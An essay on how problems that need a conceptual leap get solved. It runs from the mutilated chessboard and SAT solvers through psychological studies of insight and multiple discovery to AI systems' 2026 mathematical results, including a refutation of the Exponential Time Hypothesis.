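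People tend to ignore the colours of a chessboard because they are so familiar, but someone who sees "bread" and "butter" on a board will probably wonder why the words are there. The labels and hints only made people more likely to think about the right feature of the board, which is guidance in the sense used earlier. They gave no part of the proof.

Without such guidance, extra time can make very little difference. One graduate student in chemical engineering worked on the puzzle for 18 hours and filled 61 pages of a notebook without solving it.

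A solver can also reach the proof gradually. Anyone who manages to place 30 dominoes has covered 30 squares of each colour, so the two squares left over are always black. Someone who notices this after several failures has a strong clue and only has to work out why it happens. Kaplan and Simon found that looking for such invariants, features that stay the same from one attempt to the next, helped people solve the puzzle. The apparent jump can therefore consist of smaller steps of trying, noticing and explaining. But a solver has to be watching the colours to notice the pattern, and a blank board has none.

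### McCarthy's challenge

The computer scientist John McCarthy had already proposed the same puzzle as a test for machines in *A Tough Nut for Proof Procedures* (1964). He wrote it as 15 logical sentences about which neighbouring squares share a domino, without mentioning colours, and challenged programmers to have a machine show that the sentences contradict each other. He could not see how to use the counting argument to guide the proof methods of the time, and he aimed the challenge at optimists who expected efficient general methods to prove significant theorems.

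One of those methods was resolution, which derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A, or C". A program applies this rule repeatedly until it reaches a contradiction. For the chessboard, the program starts from the statements that at least one domino covers each square and that no two dominoes cover the same square.

McCarthy was right about resolution. Dantchev and Riis (2001) proved in *"Planar" Tautologies, Hard for Resolution* that on a board with 2n rows and 2n columns, every resolution proof needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some constant c greater than zero. Michael Alekhnovich also proved an exponential lower bound. These bounds apply even to the shortest proof, so a solver that guessed every step correctly would still need exponentially many steps. In terms of conceptual jump size, guidance raises the probability of trying the right proof, but here that proof takes too long to write down,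 so the solver needs a different kind of proof.

Most modern SAT solvers, the programs used for such logical problems, are based on resolution and have the same difficulty. Bryant, Battleman and Heule (2026) report in *Apply All, Prove Once* that Kissat, one such solver, generates a proof with more than 65 million statements for a 20-by-20 board.

### A shortcut found by search

In *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards* (2019), Marijn Heule, Benjamin Kiesl and Armin Biere described another short proof, which does not use colours. They found it by examining proofs that a program had generated. The program used a stronger kind of reasoning than resolution. It could discard an arrangement of dominoes, even one that might be part of a full covering, if another arrangement would work just as well in its place.

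Two horizontal dominoes, one directly below the other, cover a block of four squares that two vertical dominoes could also cover. Swapping the horizontal pair for the vertical pair in any full covering therefore gives another full covering. The solver can ignore every arrangement with such a horizontal pair and still find a full covering if one exists.

A similar swap applies to a block two squares wide and three high. A horizontal domino above two vertical ones can move to the bottom while the vertical ones move up. Ruling out both patterns everywhere on the board removes so many arrangements that an ordinary solver can quickly rule out the rest. For the 20 by 20 board, the proof has 7,598 steps, or about half a million once translated into a simpler format for a formally verified checker. Heule and his colleagues could produce a proof for a 50 by 50 board in about a second.

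The program's own proofs were much longer than these, but they contained some unusually short statements. The researchers noticed those statements and turned them into a general argument, then wrote a tool to apply it everywhere.

A program called SaDiCaL did more of the work alone. Heule, Kiesl and Biere, in *Encoding Redundancy for Satisfaction-Driven Clause Learning*, describe how it pauses before each new choice and asks whether it can safely discard the current partial arrangement. Answering means solving a smaller logical problem, so the solver solves many easy problems on the way to solving a hard one. They compared it with the winner of the 2018 SAT Competition:

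| Board | 2018 winner | SaDiCaL |
|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 52 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 16 × 16 | 380 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 17 × 17 | 2,418 seconds | 26 seconds |
| 18 × 18 | over 3,600 seconds | 44 seconds |

Each extra row and column multiplied the winner's time by about seven. If that continued, a computer a million times faster would let the winner handle boards only about seven rows larger in the same time. SaDiCaL's time grew much more slowly.

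A program can find a shortcut by search, without a flash of insight. But people had chosen the stronger kind of reasoning and designed the test that SaDiCaL runs before each choice. With an older, slightly stricter version of that test, it failed to solve even the 15 by 15 board within an hour. Search could find the shortcut only after people had described the problem in a way that made each step short and easy to check.

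Bryant and colleagues similarly broke the original colouring proof into many small steps by working through the board one column at a time. If the missing corners are white, the first column has one more black square than white. Vertical dominoes cover equal numbers of each colour, so the horizontal dominoes that reach into the second column must cover one more black square than white in the first. Their other halves cover one extra white square in the second column. That column has equal numbers of both colours, so the dominoes that reach from it into the third must cover one extra black square in the second. The same surplus passes from column to column until the last, which would need one more white square than black but has one fewer.

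A program can check this without counting the whole board, and it only needs to remember the remainder when the surplus is divided by three. Bryant and colleagues used this method to write proofs for boards with more than 1,000 rows. They also turned repeated blocks of the argument into lemmas, which they proved once and then reused. This made the proofs for boards of 380 rows or more shorter than the statement of the puzzle.

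People supplied the idea here and the small steps came afterwards, so a finished proof that divides neatly into steps is poor evidence that anyone discovered it that way. The same is true of Lawrence Paulson's much earlier computer-checked version. In *A simple formalization and proof for the mutilated chess board* (1996), Paulson calls the exercise an object lesson in choosing a good formalization, a choice he made himself.

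### What solvers feel before they find the answer

Psychologists call the chessboard an insight problem. Batchelder and Alexander (2012), in *Insight Problem Solving*, contrast insight problems with move problems, such as the Tower of Hanoi, which give the solver a clear starting position and a set of allowed moves. People working on an insight problem often get stuck and then suddenly see the answer. Gestalt psychologists, who studied how people perceive things as wholes, explained this as a spontaneous restructuring of the problem. Others think it is ordinary problem solving that feels sudden.

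Newell and Simon's approach in the General Problem Solver works well for move problems. According to *What makes an insight problem?*, the approach has not explained much about insight, except in Kaplan and Simon's work on the chessboard, and this failure is one argument that insight is a special process.

In *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving* (1987), Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe tried to measure the suddenness of insight directly. They gave students algebra exercises and insight problems. In one insight problem, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake on day 60, and students had to work out when the lilies cover half of it (day 59). Every 15 seconds, the students marked a line from cold to hot to show how close they felt to a solution.

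On the algebra exercises, the ratings tended to rise gradually during the last minute before a correct answer, while on the insight problems they rose little until the answer came. The students also ranked the problems beforehand by how likely they thought they were to solve them. These rankings predicted their results moderately well for algebra (an average correlation of 0.40) but barely at all for insight problems (0.08). On average, they expected to solve 59% of the insight problems but solved 34%.

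In an earlier experiment by Metcalfe, people's feeling of closeness to the answer rose by at most one point on a ten-point scale before 78% of their correct solutions to insight problems and anagrams. It rose more gradually before wrong answers. A solver who used this feeling to decide which ideas to pursue would often have chosen the wrong ones.

The difference between the two kinds of problem was real but not large. Metcalfe and Wiebe report a correlation of 0.35 between problem type and how steeply the ratings rose, which means that the algebra exercise had the steeper rise in about two out of three comparisons. Later experiments have not always found a difference. Metcalfe and Wiebe also proposed defining insight by the sudden rise in the ratings. This would give psychologists a clear test for insight, but it would make it true by definition that insight feels sudden, and leave open whether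 the thinking behind it is different.

Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba had argued against a special process of insight in 1981. If a problem is hard only because people lack one crucial idea, they should solve it once they are told the idea, but Weisberg and Alba found that they often did not. Defenders of insight replied that a problem may also need other work, so Metcalfe and Wiebe chose problems that needed as little other work as possible.

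Both sides may be partly right. *Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem* describes tests in which 168 people had to rearrange matchsticks that formed five squares. One kind of hint narrowed the search, and another encouraged people to see the figure differently. Neither did much alone, but together they clearly raised the number of solutions. Seeing the figure differently was not enough if there were still too many moves to try.

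### Small steps that people don't notice

A sudden feeling could also be the end of a gradual process that the solver is unaware of. Macmillan's psychology textbook describes work by Kenneth Bowers and colleagues (1990) that supports this. They showed people pairs of three-word lists. The words in one list shared an associate, as "playing", "credit" and "report" share "card", and the words in the other did not. People who couldn't find the shared word still picked the right list more often than chance. They had apparently made some progress without knowing what it was.

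Other experiments also suggest that people can't observe much of this work. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks found in 1993 that thinking aloud made people worse at insight problems but not at other problems. This fits a special process for insight and unconscious small steps equally well, since putting thoughts into words might interfere with either.

Working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once, also matters. In *Implicit Learning in Problem Solving*, people took longer to solve a puzzle called Balls and Boxes the first time if they also had to remember something else, and they were unaware of what they had learned about the puzzle. This suggests that even learning people don't notice can depend on working memory. The puzzle consists of a sequence of moves, so the result is only indirect evidence about insight. If it does apply to insight, it adds to the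 doubt about whether writing things down can fully make up for limited working memory.

Chess players provide better evidence on what makes a step large. *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep* (2019) reports that chess experts did better than others on the mutilated chessboard, but felt less of an "Aha!" when they solved it. *Surprise! Why Insightful Solution Is Pleasurable* notes that the experts had no advantage on a puzzle about eight coins, where chess knowledge was irrelevant. The colours of the squares are part of how chess players think about the board, so the proof is close to what they already know.

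The same idea can therefore be a jump for one person and a short step for another. This fits the notion of conceptual jump size, which depends on what the solver knows. It also makes the size of human jumps harder to use as evidence about other minds. A mind that represents problems differently might use routine steps to reach an idea that nearly every human needs luck to find, and might struggle with something a chess player sees at once.

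### Discoveries made more than once

Historians can count how often several people made the same discovery, though they can't track how close each person felt to a solution along the way. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently at about the same time. It concludes that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any one inventor.

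Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gives the standard examples, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). Brian Potter, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, adds the jet engine and the integrated circuit, which Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented in 1959. Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office with the telephone a few hours before his competitor Elisha Gray.

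The sociologist Robert Merton went further in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, arguing that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. The historian John Hedley Brooke explains that Merton saw multiple discovery as the rule and thought that discoveries with a single author needed explaining. Merton believed that most of these would have been made by others too, but that other researchers stop working on a problem once a result is in print, so nobody learns how close they were. Scientists' worry about priority supports this, because they would have less reason to worry if nobody else was likely to find the same thing.

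A list of discoveries made independently by several people doesn't show how common such discoveries are, because it leaves out those that only one person made and those that nobody has made yet. Two inventions can also share a name but work differently. Most of the people on the list had read the same books and papers, so their agreement is better evidence of what an idea required in a particular period and culture than of how hard it would be for a mind with a different starting point.

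Chance could produce many of the coincidences. Kevin Kelly (2010) writes in *What Technology Wants* that the psychologist Dean Simonton analyzed the Ogburn and Thomas list and found that the numbers of discoveries with two, three or more discoverers roughly followed a Poisson distribution. This distribution describes how often an event happens when many people each have a small, independent chance of causing it, so the pattern would make sense if inventors were close to interchangeable.

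Suppose that on average one person would make a discovery in a given period. There is then a 37% chance that nobody makes it, a 37% chance that exactly one person does, and a 26% chance that two or more do. A world with many discoveries made by more than one person could therefore be missing many others that were just as easy.

### What this implies for faster or more numerous minds

If discoveries come in small steps as soon as the parts are ready, minds that are faster but otherwise like ours would make the same discoveries we do, only sooner. More minds would help less, at least where each step depends on the one before. A thousand researchers can't take the fifth step until somebody has taken the fourth, and many will duplicate each other's work, as Gray and Bell did with the telephone. More minds would be most useful for working on separate problems and making sure that every easy step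 was taken. A mind with better ideas would have a smaller advantage in such a world, because ordinary minds would soon reach most of the same ideas.

Some simple methods, such as Karatsuba's way of multiplying, went undiscovered long after everything they required was available. Doctors had listened to chests by ear since antiquity, but René Laennec invented the stethoscope only in 1816, when he rolled up some paper and listened through the tube. The proof that swaps pairs of dominoes is a smaller example. It needs no more mathematics than the colouring proof, yet Heule and his colleagues presented it as new more than seventy years after Black posed the puzzle.

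These delays could have different causes. Few people before Karatsuba had asked how much work multiplication requires, and few people who knew the colouring proof had a reason to look for another. If neglect caused a delay, more minds should help a great deal, even if they were no cleverer than we are, because they could work on questions that nobody thinks are worth a human career.

The other possibility is that many people looked but were very unlikely to try the right idea. In the Poisson calculation, if the expected number of discoverers is one, then with ten times as many people there is only about a 1 in 22,000 chance that everyone misses the discovery. If the expected number is one-hundredth, ten times as many people would still have a 90% chance of missing it. Making each person ten times faster has the same effect, if it gives them ten times as many independent tries. A mind whose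 habits made the right idea a hundred times more likely would do better than either.

Tries are also less independent than the calculation assumes. People who learned the same methods tend to overlook the same things, and copies of one mind would do so even more consistently. A thousand copies of the chemical engineering student, all starting from the same board, might fill 61,000 pages with much the same failures. If they were a thousand different people instead, a few would probably be chess players, who might notice something the student missed.

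## What AI systems discovered in 2026 that people had missed

From 1999 onwards, computer scientists built hundreds of results on the assumption that a certain kind of logic puzzle takes exponential time to solve. In October 2026, AI systems at two companies found methods that take less. The methods consist of adding and multiplying numbers in a prescribed order, so any computer of the past few decades could have executed them, but, as with Karatsuba's multiplication, nobody had discovered them. One of the companies disclosed how much its system wrote while finding its method.

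### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The puzzle, 3-SAT, has n variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Each clause mentions at most three variables. The solver has to determine whether some assignment satisfies every clause. Checking every assignment takes 2ⁿ tries, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables.

Better methods already existed. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) gives about 2^(0.4092 × n) steps for the best one that doesn't rely on chance. With 100 variables, that is about two trillion steps, roughly as many as trying every setting of 41 variables. Researchers had kept lowering the number in front of n, and the question was whether they could lower it to zero.

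Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. As stated in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), the hypothesis is that there is a constant ε greater than zero such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in O(2^(εn)) time, where the O means that a constant factor doesn't matter. 3-SAT can be translated into many other problems, so anyone who assumed the hypothesis could prove that those problems are hard too.

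Both of the new algorithms take

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n)) steps

for some constant C, ignoring smaller factors. The fraction that multiplies n shrinks as n grows, so it eventually falls below any ε. It shrinks very slowly, as these values show for C = 1 and natural logarithms:

| Variables (n) | log log n / √(log n) |
|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.71 |
| 10¹² | 0.63 |
| 10⁸⁰ | 0.38 |
| 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.16 |

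The refutation is therefore complete but narrow. An algorithm that took 2^(n^0.99) steps would be a far bigger improvement for large enough n, and a conjecture that Stearns and Hunt made in 1990 still rules it out. Brunner and colleagues show that many results that assumed ETH still hold under the older conjecture, with slightly smaller exponents. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow adds, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), that the new algorithm does not help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT requires too many variables.

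### How the algorithms work

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain OpenAI's main method with a small example. The method counts satisfying assignments. This is at least as hard as finding out whether one exists, but algebra can do more with a count than with a yes or no.

Each clause gets a score of 1 if an assignment satisfies it and 0 if not. The product of the scores is 1 if the assignment satisfies every clause and 0 otherwise, so adding up the products over all assignments gives the number of satisfying assignments.

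Counting would be much easier if the puzzle split into independent parts. Suppose 100 variables formed two groups of 50, with no clause containing variables from both. A solver could count the satisfying assignments of each group separately and multiply the two counts. This takes 2 × 2⁵⁰ tries instead of 2¹⁰⁰, about 560 trillion times fewer. Hard puzzles don't split this way, because their clauses connect variables from all over the puzzle.

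OpenAI's method changes the puzzle gradually until it does fall apart, and works out the original count from what it finds there. Take three variables, written as 1 for true and 0 for false, and two clauses, "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃". Five of the eight assignments satisfy both. The clauses share x₂, so the puzzle doesn't split. Now replace x₂ in the second clause only with the blend

(1 − T) × x₂ + T × x₃,

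where T works like a dial. At T = 0 the blend is x₂ and the puzzle is the original one. At T = 1 it is x₃, and the second clause no longer mentions x₂ at all.

The sum of the products now depends on T. When x₃ is 1, the second clause scores 1, and three settings of x₁ and x₂ satisfy the first clause, which contributes 3. When x₃ is 0, the second clause scores (1 − T) × x₂, so only the two settings with x₂ = 1 contribute, adding 2 × (1 − T). The total is 5 − 2T.

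At T = 1, the puzzle splits into one group with three satisfying assignments and another with one, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The total changes linearly with T, falling by 2 for each unit increase. At T = 0, which is the original puzzle, the count is therefore 3 + 2 = 5.

With more variables, the line becomes a curve, and the solver needs its value and slope at several positions of the dial. Usually no position cuts every connection, so the method lets clauses use a few summaries of other groups, such as how many of their variables are true, and tries every combination of these summaries. Smaller groups are quicker to search but need more summaries. Using fewer dial positions means more work on slopes, which are slow to compute because each slope again involves variables from several groups. Most of the difficulty is in keeping all of this work well below 2ⁿ at the same time.

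Anthropic's algorithm works on a network, which Majdoddin describes as K points with a string of bits on the link between each pair of points and a table of numbers at each point. The count is a sum over all possible strings. The algorithm rewrites the condition that both ends of a link carry the same string as a sum of positive and negative terms, each of which is easy to calculate in its own way. It then merges points into groups and repeats the process on the smaller network.

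Each further level of this recursion roughly squares the number of points, K, and multiplies the exponent by about 1/√2. Squaring K doubles its logarithm, so the exponent falls in proportion to 1/√(log K), which explains the square root in the running time. The best bound in OpenAI's preprint comes from a network method in an appendix.

The techniques behind these results were mostly old. Dias and Lima list error-correcting codes, a method dating back to Charles Hermite in the nineteenth century for reconstructing curves from values and slopes, and a technique for thinning out clauses that Impagliazzo and Paturi had themselves helped develop. Majdoddin's smallest version of Anthropic's algorithm uses the eight-square identity, known for about two centuries, which states that the product of two sums of eight squares is also a sum of eight squares.

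The new step in OpenAI's main method was a change of representation, as in the colouring proof for the mutilated chessboard. A solver who thinks of the count in 3-SAT as one point on a curve can look for easier points on that curve, instead of only looking for ways to skip some of the assignments in a list.

### Fourteen million tokens

According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on 16 October with 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and the result has a proof that can be checked in Lean. An internal OpenAI model independently reached a similar result. Dias and Lima date the first version of OpenAI's preprint to 17 October, although OpenAI announced it only on the 26th. Several people have since written simpler proofs, including an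 18-page one described in Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

Fourteen million tokens are roughly ten million words. A mathematician who wrote 1,000 words of notes a day would take almost 29 years to write that many. Many mathematicians work for longer than that, so a defender of the universality argument can treat the discovery as a matter of speed, and not an extreme one.

But the whole community had far more time for the question than one person has in a career. If each person had been as likely as Claude to try the right idea, somebody would probably have found it, provided enough people were looking. It isn't clear that enough were. Brunner and colleagues estimate that hundreds if not thousands of bounds in the literature rest on ETH, so many people had a use for the hypothesis. Fewer had a reason to try to disprove it, and those who believed it had a reason not to try.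 The same uncertainty applies to Karatsuba's method.

The number of tokens also limits how many ideas the model can have written out. Suppose a description of the core algorithm takes 1,000 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of that length, and 14 million tokens are enough for only 14,000 of them. Many texts would describe the same algorithm in different words, so the real odds were much better, but blind search is still not feasible. Much of the model's guidance must have been mathematical knowledge that specialists share, and nobody can say how many bits of guidance it had beyond that. The 14 million figure would be less impressive if it left out many similar runs that failed.

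Two AI models found the idea a day apart, 27 years after the conjecture was posed, so it was evidently within reach of the AI systems of autumn 2026. That doesn't mean the idea was easy for people, because the two models had learned from much of the same literature and probably approach problems more like each other than like a human specialist.

### A faster method that saves no time

The running time contains a constant C that OpenAI's preprint doesn't give. Dias and Lima calculated how large a puzzle has to be before the general bound beats trying every assignment. The puzzle needs about 10³² variables if C is 2, and 10¹²⁶ if C is 3, which is far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

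In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the preprint's own parameters to calculate how large an input must be before the program does anything new. The algorithm with the best bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. The algorithm in the main text remains an exhaustive search up to an even larger size. On any input that fits into a computer's memory, both algorithms therefore try every assignment, which people could already do.

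Anthropic's algorithm is no more useful. Majdoddin compared its bound with the best existing methods for counting solutions, on puzzles with as many clauses as variables. The original version's bound is better only above about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses. Within days of the announcement, Majdoddin worked with Claude on a series of improvements that lowered this threshold to about 2⁴²⁰. For 3-SAT in general, the estimated threshold is still around 2 to the power of 8.6 billion variables. Majdoddin also proved that, judged by the main term of its running time, no algorithm built on the same grid-like plan can help with general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so a practical method would need a different idea.

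Like Hutter's algorithm, this discovery is faster only on inputs too large for anyone to have, so it has no practical use for speeding up computation. The case does little to support critics of the universality argument who expect a superior mind's ideas to give it power over the world, but it does give them a clear example of a procedure that every computer could execute and that nobody had discovered.

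The idea may still prove useful indirectly. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), a post about an earlier batch of AI results, Scott Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of them. One was a method for computing the Fourier transform, a standard signal-processing tool, that improves very slightly on the usual running time. But he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in the papers would find new uses for them, some of them practical.

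### Points, fluids, matrices and primes

ETH was one of many long-standing questions that AI systems helped settle in 2026. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

A square grid has many pairs of points at distance exactly 1. If neighbouring points are 1/5 apart, every point away from the edge has 12 others at distance 1, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². A grid of n points therefore has about 6n such pairs. In a finer grid, 25 can be replaced by a number that is a sum of two squares in more ways. This gives more pairs, but the number per point grows extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every δ above zero the number of pairs eventually stays below n^(1+δ). The model found arrangements that exceed this bound for some fixed δ.

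The counterexample used known tools from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the whole numbers. Some of these systems provide more suitable distances than the grid does. The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called the result a "spectacular solution", according to The Washington Post, which also reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck attributed it to a general model working without human input. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood said that belief in the conjecture had held people back. Someone who expects the grid to be nearly the best will try to prove it rather than spend months looking for a better arrangement.

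The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September, OpenAI published a proof that, under a smooth outside force, the fluid's speed in these equations can become infinite. Live Science reported that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. It built on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had constructed such blowups for related equations. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the approach after hearing of unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

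The school method for multiplying two n × n matrices needs n³ products. Between 1990 and 2024, researchers lowered the best known exponent from about 2.3755 to about 2.3713. In 2026 it fell to about 2.25, roughly thirty times the drop over those 34 years. The exponent describes how the number of operations grows as n becomes very large, and the earlier record methods were too slow for matrices of any realistic size.

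The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, and implies that the error in a simple formula for the number of primes up to x grows hardly faster than √x. Up to 10¹², for example, the formula is off by 38,263, while √x is a million. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the hypothesis on 20 November. In October an OpenAI model had proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Tim Santens, a mathematician who responded in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had considered even that "complete science fiction".

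| Result | Question open since | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | 1946 | a general model, no human input |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | 2000, as a prize problem | about 10,000 agents for 88 hours |
| Refutation of ETH | 1999 | 14 million tokens, no human input (Anthropic) |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | a mathematician with internal Claude models |

### How often the systems succeed

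Famous successes are weak evidence of how good a solver is unless its failures are also recorded. OpenAI's release of 6 October is more informative because the company gave the number of problems its model attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of 9%. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which is about 6% of all the problems attempted. By 10 October, it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others.

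The results took an average of about three hours of computing each, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to 1 to 20 million tokens. The 14 million tokens for ETH are within that range. OpenAI also said almost all the results came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

djbinder measured the effect on mathematics as a whole by ranking open problems according to how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved or refuted in the six months to early December. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four.

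Counterexamples were a minority of the AI results, despite a common suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding them. A counterexample can be a single object that passes a test, so a long search might find one without much insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share in OpenAI's release, 78 out of 372.

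This is stronger evidence against the suspicion than for any other explanation. The unit-distance result is a counterexample that nobody would have found just by rearranging points, and a general proof can be a routine application of a known theorem.

### Wide search, better guidance or new ideas

Navier–Stokes is the best case for wide search with known tools. Ten thousand agents did a hundred years of work in 88 hours, starting from a published construction. The October release was wide in a different sense. The model tried thousands of problems but spent only a few hours on each, so it can't have explored many approaches to any one of them. Even counting failures, and assuming each took as long as a success, OpenAI needed only about 32 hours of computing per result.

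When a short search succeeds, that suggests it was well guided, at least on those problems. The model didn't solve the other 91% in three hours. Some of them may need a larger jump, and others may have no solution of the kind the model was looking for.

AI systems' sense of which method to try seems to come partly from knowing many fields. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long times. Proofs and Prompts quotes him as astonished to find the trick, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that he thought could not be further apart. Every step was available in print, but someone who knew one of those problems well may never have come across the trick.

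An advantage in memory seems to explain only part of this. A defender of the universality argument can point out that a model has read far more than any person. But access to Sauer's papers isn't enough, because the solver also has to pick this trick out of the many thousands it has read about, for a problem where no specialist had thought of it.

Human guidance can also point away from the answer. Besides Wood's remark on the unit-distance conjecture, Nature quotes Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, who wrote that it was as if AI had discovered a chess opening that everyone had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention". Levin thought people's broad agreement on which ideas are neat was a sign that human guessing is efficient. These cases suggest that the agreement also has a drawback, because people who find the same ideas ugly will all leave them untried. A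 mind with different habits could find such ideas early without being better at mathematics in general, though it would presumably have blind spots of its own.

It is harder to say precisely whether AI systems had new ideas, because any finished proof can be broken down into familiar steps. A reasonable test is whether the idea works on problems other than the one it came from. The unit-distance proof passes, because within a week people had adapted its technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Anthropic's recursion also passes, because Majdoddin used it to count the assignments that satisfy exactly j clauses, for every j, which refutes a separate hypothesis about 3-SAT. By this standard, AI systems had some new ideas in 2026, although they built them from existing ideas, as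 Karatsuba did.

Neglect alone could explain part of the record. OpenAI announced in August that its model Astra had solved ten open problems, one of them by proving that non-sofic groups exist. These are infinite systems of symmetries that finite shufflings can't imitate closely. Two models that were already public then proved the same thing in ordinary chat sessions. thezvi concluded in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the barrier is often as simple as asking the right question and letting the model work. People already knew from the announcement which question to ask and that an answer was within reach.

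People still supplied most of the questions. Erdős stated many of his problems ambiguously, and Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects them, worked out the most sensible version of each. This takes research taste, the skill of choosing which problem, approach or experiment to pursue, and the results of 2026 provide little evidence about whether AI systems have it. Every result could also be checked, because a computer or a patient reader can verify a proof. The results are therefore weak evidence about the kind of discovery Putnam considered, where someone has to find a rule in the data and nothing can certify that it is the right one.

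The hardest cases for the universality argument are questions that many people had worked on for a long time, because neglect can't easily explain why they missed the answers. The Riemann hypothesis is the clearest example, but a mathematician took part in that proof. A model working alone solved the unit-distance problem, which carried a $500 prize, but most people had probably been trying to prove the conjecture. Neither case separates a difference in the quality of thinking from the effects of speed, reading and belief. Together, though, they make it hard to argue that human mathematicians' guidance was already close to the best possible.

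### Cavemen and the moon

Fortnow doesn't expect this progress to settle P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, posted on Computational Complexity on 3 December 2026, he writes that he believes the answer is no and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine".

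His reason is that too many steps are missing. Refuting ETH took one algorithm, but proving that P and NP differ requires showing that every fast algorithm fails. That includes every possible neural network, and researchers don't yet understand why neural networks work as well as they do. He compares using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon, with "too much to do on the way".

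A commenter named Patrick replied that AI may soon do hundreds of years' worth of mathematical research in months or even days, so Fortnow would have to be confident that people couldn't settle the question in hundreds of years either. Patrick's example was the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. It must once have looked hopeless, because a proof has to rule out every possible arrangement, but people eventually proved it with techniques that didn't exist when Kepler posed it. Patrick was more willing to believe that today's AI systems will fail, though not certain even of that.

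A formal proof can be checked mechanically, so universal search would find one if it exists. The disagreement is over how far the proof is from existing mathematics. Fortnow has a point that cavemen could not have got to the moon by adding more cavemen. They first needed metallurgy, calculus and rocket fuel, each of which depended on earlier discoveries. But their descendants, with brains much like theirs, made those discoveries one after another and got there. The comparison is therefore a much stronger argument against sending a crowd of agents straight at the problem than against systems that can develop the missing mathematics along the way, faster than people did.

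## Whether more attempts can replace better guesses

Suppose a solver has a probability p of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Defenders of the universality argument can use this formula to express better thinking as an equivalent gain in speed. A solver with a one-in-a-million chance of success on each try reaches an even chance after about 693,000 tries. If a better solver has an even chance on its first try, the weaker one can match it by working about 693,000 times as fast.

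| Chance per try (p) | Tries for an even chance | Tries for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 459 |
| 1 in a million | 693,000 | 4.6 million |
| 1 in 10³⁰ | 7 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10³⁰ |

If each guess has a small, independent probability p of being right, a solver needs about 0.69/p tries for an even chance of success. A solver whose guesses are a thousand times less likely to be right therefore needs a thousand times as many tries. When p is one in a million, an even chance takes about 693,000 tries. Ten thousand agents, the number OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem, could make that many if each made about 70.

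### When extra tries stop helping

If p is zero, the formula gives zero for any k. A language model's p is never exactly zero, because the model gives some probability to every possible next piece of text and so could in principle write any proof. The same is true of a machine that types letters at random, and in practice a chance of 1 in 10³⁰ is as bad as zero.

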